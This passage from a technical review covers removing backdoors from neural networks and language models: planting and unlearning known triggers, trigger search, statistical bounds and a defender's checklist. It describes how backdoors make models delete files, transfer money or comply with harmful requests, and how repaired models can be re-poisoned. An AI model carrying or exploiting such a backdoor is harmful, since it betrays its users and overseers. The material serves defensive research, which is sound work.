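The figures are counts. The first four rows can also be read as percentages, because excluding the 15 failed plantings leaves 100 runs. Erasure was the outcome in 56% of those runs and 49% of all 115 attempts. The 56% figure is fairer, because a defender would notice a failed planting and could try again.

The original attack had almost stopped working in the redirected runs too, so planting disabled it in 75 of 100 cases. It isn't clear how much of this came from the new trigger. Half of the planting data was ordinary examples, and Huang and colleagues didn't fine-tune the same backdoored models on ordinary examples alone. Judging by the length of the original training, two epochs of planting would take somewhat under 2,000 steps. Zhan and colleagues drastically weakened their coding backdoors with 3,000 batches of clean data,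 so ordinary forgetting could account for much of the 56%.

How the attacker writes the poisoned examples may also matter. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived especially well and rebuilt them with examples generated by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five. Because the group chose these backdoors for their survival, some might also have failed if it had repeated the original runs. Repeating them with the original generator and a new random seed would show how much of the change was luck.

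### Redirected triggers

In a redirected run, the attacker's trigger may set off the defender's response. This matters if the defender stops after planting, without unlearning. Huang and colleagues describe the defender's response as benign, but they drew it from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, so a trigger that used to make the model delete files could now make it transfer money. A real defender should choose a harmless response, such as "No comment today".

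The label "redirected" covers more than such takeovers. The old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only eight of the 19 runs. In most of the others, the model announced that it had seen the trigger but usually took neither action. Some runs counted as erased also contained hidden takeovers, in which the model no longer announced the trigger but the old trigger still produced the new action.

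Takeovers were more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages (six of ten redirected runs), than when the types differed (two of nine). No original backdoor fully persisted when the types matched. Huang and colleagues suggest that planting the known trigger overwrites a link the two triggers share.

Their training data make such sharing likely. Every poisoned example included an announcement, and its wording was the same for triggers of the same type, such as "Language trigger detected!" for all four languages. An attacker has no reason to include an announcement, let alone the same one as the defender, so the result for matching types may be weaker outside these experiments. A defender also wouldn't know which type to match.

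Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to deliberately cause redirection. They plant two known triggers that both produce the response "What can I say" and add a loss that pulls the model's final-layer activity for the two triggers together. Unknown triggers then tend to produce the same response, which the defender can train away. A related method, *P2P* (2025), keeps the defender's trigger in every prompt during use, rather than unlearning it, to hold the model to a set of safe outputs.

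### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of unlearning. In one, the model learns to complete the user's task without mentioning the defender's trigger. In the other, it learns to announce the trigger, decline the planted action and continue with the task.

The defender's own backdoor stopped working completely in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it worked 1% or 2% of the time. The original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs with silent unlearning and 14 of 18 with refusals. These counts include many backdoors that planting had already disabled, so they overstate how well unlearning works on the most persistent ones. Still, few original backdoors remained in any form after both steps.

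In the refusal runs, recognition was separated from action: the model still announced the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the planted action. In the toy model, this means b stays high and v falls. Only a change in v carries over to an unknown trigger, so refusals should be the better way to reach one. They did slightly worse in the results, though the difference between 21 of 22 and 14 of 18 could easily be chance.

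A repaired model may also still recognize the original trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which output words each layer's activity promotes. The trigger was a network address that had caused a money transfer. The repaired model completed the task normally, but words connected with the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers.

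This is weak evidence that the model still recognises the specific address. Before the repair, similar words were prominent even when the address was harmless and the backdoor did not activate, so they may only show that the model checks addresses. The group also fitted the lens to backdoor and unlearning examples instead of general text, which could make trigger words more prominent. Applying the lens to the repaired model with a harmless address would help test whether the words are a response to the specific address.

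If the model still recognizes the trigger, later training might attach a new action to it. In a similar result from Sanderson and colleagues, deactivated backdoors made models easier to poison again.

A preliminary comparison of eight pairs suggests that two backdoors can share activity without sharing many weights. Of the 1,000 weights that changed most when the original backdoor went in, at most four were also among the 1,000 that changed most when the known one was planted. The equivalent overlap for neurons ranged from 23% to 79%. Neither measure clearly separated the backdoors that were erased from those that survived.

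### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four backdoors into a model together, planting a new one erased the originals in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were redirected or weakened, and few kept their full strength.

Unlearning still reached most of them. With all the original triggers unknown, unlearning the defender's new backdoor brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%.

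The often-quoted result of 52 out of 60 comes from an easier situation, in which the defender knows one of the attacker's triggers, perhaps from an incident. The group unlearned that backdoor directly, without planting anything, and then tested the others in the same model:

| Backdoors in the model | Others cleared |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 30 of 36 |

Unlearning the network-address trigger helped least, and in one model a backdoor triggered by French still worked every time. So a defender who finds and removes one trigger has probably weakened the others, but they may still work.

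### Eight backdoors and a clean-text control

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this kind of transfer with a control that Huang and colleagues lack. It covers six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Eight triggers, each made of three unusual words, switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The French and German backdoors in Gaperon came from its original pretraining, and all the others came from 50 steps of further training.

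The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps on web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts and kept the original continuation. Each step used 1,024 texts, so about 205 of the 20,480 texts contained the trigger.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing "BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. The two name backdoors were the hardest to remove this way. Their average ASR stayed near 100% after the removal of backdoors from other classes, and even removing one of them didn't reliably remove the other. In Gaperon-8B, removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added in a later training stage, also weakened the French and German ones from pretraining.

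The control model was trained for the same 20 steps on web text without triggers, and its backdoors kept working as before. Natural forgetting therefore can't explain the transfer, which must come from the roughly 200 triggered texts. Backdoors can still fade over longer training. Souly and colleagues watched one decline over 1,700 or more steps, and *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps on ordinary text removed a backdoor completely.

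To explain when removing one backdoor also removes another, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and feed-forward block on inputs containing a given trigger. They compared the changes from removing another backdoor with those from removing the trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the two patterns were, the lower the trigger's remaining ASR, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 in Gaperon. The ASR often stayed high until the patterns were quite similar, then dropped sharply.

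That correlation is partly built in, because two models that both ignore a trigger should process it in similar ways. Computing the measure also requires the trigger and, for comparison, a model whose backdoor has been successfully removed, so a defender can't use it on an unknown backdoor.

The triggers' shared three-word form is a more serious limit, because the models might have learned to ignore any string of odd words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This doesn't settle how much the form matters, because the two backdoors were already weakly linked before the change.

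### How it compares with clean data

Three groups compared planting and unlearning with fine-tuning on clean data alone. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the attacker's trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted a second trigger for the same behaviour and then trained the model to refuse when it appeared. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, instead mixed four triggers with nonsense responses into the instruction data, then unlearned them with 128 clean examples. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

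| Test | Before | Clean data alone | Planting and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Same model, Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Same model, sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B, three triggers | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Same triggers, Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Same triggers, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 |
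| Kim and Lee, Llama2-7B, rude answers, four triggers | 89.9 | 67.0 | 0.4 |
| Same triggers, Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 46.8 | 0.1 |

Planting and unlearning has a large and consistent advantage over fine-tuning on clean data, though the comparisons may not be entirely fair. If Iwahana and colleagues' clean baseline used the same 200 refusals as the planting step, it received 125 updates, while planting and unlearning received 375 in total. More clean training might have closed some of the gap, but probably not all of it in the rows where clean data barely changed the attack success rate (ASR).

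Planting did almost nothing by itself in Iwahana and colleagues' main tests. The random-string backdoor still worked 80.8% of the time afterwards, and the style backdoor 91.9%. Huang and colleagues erased 56%, but their defender taught the model a different action that could displace the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues taught the same harmful behaviour a second time, so the training did nothing to replace it.

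Whether unlearning works can depend on the task the defender chooses. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and unlearned a backdoor that made the model answer harmless questions with an insult, the backdoor for harmful requests still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.6% in Llama, 48.5% in Qwen and 83.8% in Mistral. They conclude that the defender needs to know the attacker's goal.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the defender's response also differed from the attacker's in the other studies, where unlearning worked well. The prompts may matter instead. Kim and Lee used general instructions for both their own triggers and the attacker's, and Lin and colleagues used the same task for both. The insult experiment used harmless questions to unlearn one trigger and harmful ones to test another. Repeating it with the insult planted on harmful requests would distinguish between the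 two explanations.

### When the extra step earns its cost

Computing time is rarely the obstacle. Iwahana and colleagues needed less than nine minutes on one GPU to plant and unlearn a known trigger in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Loss of ability can be a bigger problem. On Qwen3-8B, Kim and Lee's repaired models followed 78.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 84.8% after clean fine-tuning. Planting backdoors through continued pretraining can also reduce ability. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, this stage lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 74.7% to 70.0%, apparently because of the web text rather than the backdoors.

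Planting and unlearning a known trigger seems worthwhile when the clean data don't train against the response a defender is worried about, or when only a small clean set is available. It helps less when ordinary safety training already covers that response, as clean DPO does for harmful compliance. For the savings model, a defender would sensibly plant several harmless responses across many subjects, including money, and use different kinds of trigger. Nobody has shown that such a mixture removes every backdoor, and the attack success rate for the defender's trigger can fall to zero while the rate for the attacker's stays high.

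A defender who plants a known trigger should also finish the unlearning step, because planting alone leaves a working backdoor in the model and may connect the attacker's trigger to that backdoor.

The best settings are still unknown. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 and two epochs for both planting and unlearning. They chose this schedule because it planted backdoors cleanly, which is a different aim from removing them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* found stronger transfer at higher learning rates, so a higher rate might remove some of the backdoors that survived. A longer unlearning step might too.

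Raising the learning rate is risky because the chosen rate was already too high for some models. With one backdoor triggered by French, the model completed 77% of ordinary tasks after installation at a rate of 0.00001, 4% at 0.00003 and 38% at 0.0001. These figures come from single runs, so the uneven pattern could be partly chance. The attacker always trained for four epochs and the defender for two per step, so the results don't show what happens if the attacker trains for much longer.

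A more informative test would start from the same backdoored models and compare clean training, planting alone, and planting followed by unlearning, each for the same number of steps. Running it at three learning rates, with several random seeds, would show how much of the 56% is due to the planted trigger.

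## Checking a repaired model when the trigger is unknown

Researchers measured the published ASRs with triggers they already had. The owner of a repaired model usually has no trigger to test, but they can still check how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, try the same repair on backdoors they plant themselves, and search for the attacker's trigger. Any of these checks can expose a bad repair, but none proves that an unknown backdoor is gone.

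### Accuracy on each class

Overall clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a backdoor has been removed, as the plain fine-tuning results showed. Accuracy by class is more useful, mainly before the repair, because it can expose an attack that poisons every training image of one class. After such an attack, the model may recognise almost no ordinary images of that class, and testing it on 20 of them would be enough to reveal the problem. If the attacker leaves half of the class clean, accuracy by class probably won't reveal the attack.

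After the repair, accuracy by class shows where the model got worse, but not why, because repairs also damage clean models. In tests by Karim and colleagues, FT-SAM lowered a clean ImageNet model's accuracy by more than five percentage points. Small samples also add noise. With 100 held-out images of a class, the margin of error for that class's accuracy is about five points either way.

### Test backdoors in copies of the model

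A defender can copy the suspect model, plant a backdoor with a known trigger in the copy, and run the intended repair on it. The known trigger's ASR after the repair shows whether the repair settings are strong enough to remove at least that backdoor. This trigger is used only for measurement, unlike the planted triggers in the previous section, and the defender discards the copy afterward.

Nobody seems to have tested directly how well this predicts the removal of an unknown backdoor. The CIFAR-10 results from Min and colleagues allow a rough check, because they ran seven repairs against the same six attacks at three poisoning rates. That gives 21 combinations of repair and rate. Suppose the defender uses one of the six attacks as the test and the real attacker used another:

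| Test backdoor | Combinations where its ASR fell below 10% | Of those, all five other attacks also below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13 | 5 |
| Label-consistent | 5 | 5 |

BadNets is a poor test. In eight of the 13 cases where a repair seemed to have removed it, at least one other backdoor still worked on more than a tenth of images. In all five cases where the label-consistent attack seemed to have been removed, the other backdoors had fallen below that level too. But a test picked after seeing the results can look better than it is, and the five cases come from only two repairs, FST and adversarial neural pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that look vulnerable. The label-consistent test also isn't always available, because Min and colleagues couldn't get its ASR above 10% on the German road signs even before repair.

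The result of a check also depends on the test backdoor's poisoning rate. ANP removed the label-consistent backdoor at 1% poisoning but left it almost untouched at 0.5%, so a defender who tested only at 1% would have trusted a repair that fails at 0.5%.

Testing one copy per attack isn't enough either. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, at 0.5% poisoning. Most defences had stable accuracy across runs, but more than half had attack success rates that varied widely.

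A backdoor that the defender adds with a short round of fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than one the model learned during its original training. A repair that fails to remove the planted backdoor is too weak, but the attacker's backdoor may remain even when the planted one is gone.

### Searching for an image trigger

Trigger search looks for a small change that makes the model give the same label to almost any image. *Neural Cleanse*, the best-known version, does this separately for every class. For class k, it looks for a pattern v that solves

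minimise over v: average loss(model(x + v), k) + λ‖v‖₁

The first term is small when the pattern makes the model classify images as class k. The second term is the total size of the pattern, and λ sets its weight. Changing a clean model's output should take a fairly large pattern for every class, while a small one may be enough for the attacker's class in a backdoored model.

As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains, the defender then looks for an outlier among the sizes. Suppose the ten sizes are 30, 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 104, 106 and 110. The median is 98, and the median distance from it is 6. The usual score is a size's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. The first class scores 68 / 8.9, or about 7.6, which is above the common cut-off of 2.

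This works best for small patches. A pattern that covers the whole image, like Blended's, may not be unusually small, in which case no class stands out. The overview also describes failures in which the reconstructed triggers were scattered and much larger than the real ones. In tests by Abad and colleagues, three search-based detectors, including Neural Cleanse, detected successful BadNets attacks across different networks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct.

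A trigger search can also find something that isn't a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed CIFAR-10 trigger for the aeroplane class that looks like an aeroplane. The paper proposes repairing the model first, then searching for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired one. This is a sensible way to check whether the repair removed anything, but it can't show that the repaired model is clean, because the search selects patterns that no longer work on it.

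When the trigger is unknown, it is better to search for it using only the unrepaired model, where the backdoor is strongest, and then test every pattern found on the repaired model.

### Searching for words

Searching for a trigger made of words is harder because there are so many possible phrases. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 received backdoored language models and the exact outputs the attacker wanted, and had to find the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best entries scored about 0.17 for overlap with the true triggers, against 0.14 for random guesses. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that finding some string that produces the attacker's output was much easier than finding the planted one. A repair could therefore disable the string the defender found but leave the attacker's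 trigger working.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to search for triggers on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean reference model. Three methods that use gradients to build a trigger never recovered the real one. Instead they found jailbreaks, strings that make a model stop refusing requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

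Ranking candidate words did much better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by ASR. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had added it to the list themselves. The result therefore shows only that a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. Finding a four-word phrase like "since the harbour froze" would be much harder, because a list of 24,000 words gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations.

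Another approach is to get the model to output poisoned training data it has memorised. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from the model and looks for recurring fragments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It does worse when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 samples from a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter had anything to do with the backdoor.

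A tester can sometimes activate a backdoor without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response. Clean training can remove this advantage, though. It made the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues respond more precisely to its real trigger, which is another reason to search for the trigger before the repair.

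These figures all concern backdoored models, so none of them measures how well a search predicts that a repair worked. If a search of a repaired model finds no trigger, the backdoor may be gone or just harder to find. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that several earlier search methods were never shown to recover the true trigger.

### The label correction rate

Once the defender has a trigger to test, whether planted or found, the ASR still isn't enough. Karim and colleagues also report the label correction rate, the share of triggered images that regain their true label. This is the same idea as BackdoorBench's robust accuracy. These are their results for NFT on CIFAR-10, in per cent, where the last column is what remains after subtracting the ASR and the label correction rate from 100:

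| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Label correction rate | Some other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.82 | 1.74 | 86.82 | 11.4 |
| Blended | 93.17 | 0.31 | 85.61 | 14.1 |
| WaNet | 89.65 | 2.38 | 85.70 | 11.9 |
| SIG | 87.16 | 0.12 | 55.18 | 44.7 |

Measured by ASR, the model attacked with SIG is the best repaired in the table. But SIG's stripes still make it misclassify nearly half of the images, so the repair does little to stop an attacker who only wants the model to make mistakes.

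The backdoor may not have caused all those mistakes, because the stripes could make the images harder for any model to recognise. The right comparison is a clean model's accuracy on the same striped images, which the paper doesn't report. A defender who plants test backdoors can measure that accuracy.

A model can also have a low ASR because it no longer works. Abad and colleagues looked for defences whose ASR stayed similar across datasets. Two of the three most consistent defences reduced accuracy on ImageNet to nearly zero.

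### What zero successes can show

Suppose a known trigger fails in all n trials. If its true ASR is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound rises quickly if even one trial succeeds:

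| Triggered trials | Upper bound with no successes | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Hughes and colleagues use 100 prompts from each source in one of their tests. With that many prompts, a perfect result supports only the claim that the attack's success rate is below 3%. That may not be low enough for a chatbot that samples its answers, because the attacker can try again. At a true rate of 3%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

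The trials also have to resemble the inputs the attacker would use. A hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a hundred different questions.

More importantly, the bound holds only for the trigger tested. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes an attack that needs two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. Testing either phrase alone could give no successes in a million trials, even if the pair works every time.

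The same arithmetic applies to detectors. No false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

### Side effects of a repair

A repaired model may differ from a clean one even when the old trigger fails. Sha and colleagues took a repaired CIFAR-10 model, whose BadNets attack success rate had fallen from 95.4% to 7.3%, and trained it on poisoned data again. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. At 1% poisoning, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while models repaired by various defences passed that level in three to six.

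Restoring the backdoor requires an attacker who knows the old trigger and can train the repaired model, so the risk is mostly to owners who keep updating a model on outside data. After three epochs of training with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 2.3% for a model defended with super-fine-tuning and 76.3% for one defended with anti-backdoor learning.

Sha and colleagues also tested how super-fine-tuning affects privacy, using a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a particular example was in the training set. They expected the attack to become more accurate, since the model sees its clean training images again. Instead, its accuracy on the BadNets model fell from 0.618 to 0.569, where guessing would give 0.5. They suspect that super-fine-tuning reduced overfitting.

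*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* argues that a repaired model with a low ASR can still relearn its backdoor easily. When repaired models were retrained for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned, the ASR rose by an average of about 85 points for models repaired with FST and 82 for those repaired with ANP. It stayed low for clean models and for models repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also found traces of the backdoor in repaired models with an ASR near zero, though their measure requires the true trigger and a clean model. The first paper proposes Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which computes each gradient at weights moved part of the way back towards the backdoored model, using reconstructed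 triggers as well as clean images. After the same retraining, ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoning that had been repaired with PAM had an average ASR of 4.55%.

### How published results mislead

A defender without the trigger has to rely partly on published tests, and these often make a repair look safer than it is. One common reason is that researchers choose the repair's settings using information a defender wouldn't have. The PAM paper advises choosing the method's step size by clean accuracy, but its CIFAR-10 experiments use 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack, and a real defender doesn't know which attack they face. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) argues that tuning a defence on known poisoned models makes it a supervised defence. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had set most defences' parameters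 by experiment, without explaining how to choose them for an unknown case.

Averages can hide a backdoor that survived intact. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Min and colleagues, ANP has an average ASR of 7.90% over 19 models. One of them, the label-consistent model at 0.5% poisoning, still has an ASR of 98.17%, while the other 18 average 2.9%. A printed average can also be wrong. For I-BAU, another defence in the same table, the printed average is 54.46%, but the individual results average 21.3%. The printed standard deviation of 143 is impossible for numbers between 0 and 100.

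Results at one poisoning rate may not hold at another, and the direction of the change depends on the defence. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5% lowered the average ASR from 32.0% to 20.5% for NAD but raised it from 8.3% to 47.5% for Meta-Sift, which works before training. Some of that rise may come from stronger attacks. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) had already listed too narrow a range of attack settings as a common pitfall.

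Weak attacks also make repairs look better. In Min and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, WaNet at 0.5% poisoning worked on only 16.56% of images before any repair. All seven repairs brought that rate below 1.3%, which lowers their average attack success rates but shows little about how well they remove backdoors. On Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues left out attacks that started below 20%, a rule that would have excluded this one if applied to CIFAR-10.

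### A checklist

1. Keep an untouched copy of the suspect model and measure its accuracy on each class. Investigate any class that it barely recognises.
2. Search the untouched copy for triggers, and save every candidate that works. For a language model, include variants of each phrase.
3. Plant several kinds of test backdoor in separate copies. Include one that is known to be hard to remove and at least one with 0.5% poisoning or less. Confirm that each works on most triggered inputs before the repair.
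4. Choose the repair settings on these copies, then fix them. Check them on new test backdoors that played no part in the choice.
5. Repair the suspect model. If a clean model of the same design is available, repair it in the same way and compare the loss of accuracy class by class.
6. Try every known trigger on at least 300 varied inputs. Record the ASR with its upper bound and the label correction rate, and judge the repair by its worst result.
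7. Repeat the tests with different random seeds and different divisions of the trusted data.
8. Retrain a repaired test copy on a few poisoned examples, and do the same to a clean model. If the backdoor returns much faster in the repaired copy, the repair probably left traces of it.
9. If a test backdoor survives, strengthen the repair or reject the model. If none does, write down which triggers and poisoning rates the tests covered, and screen any data used for later training.
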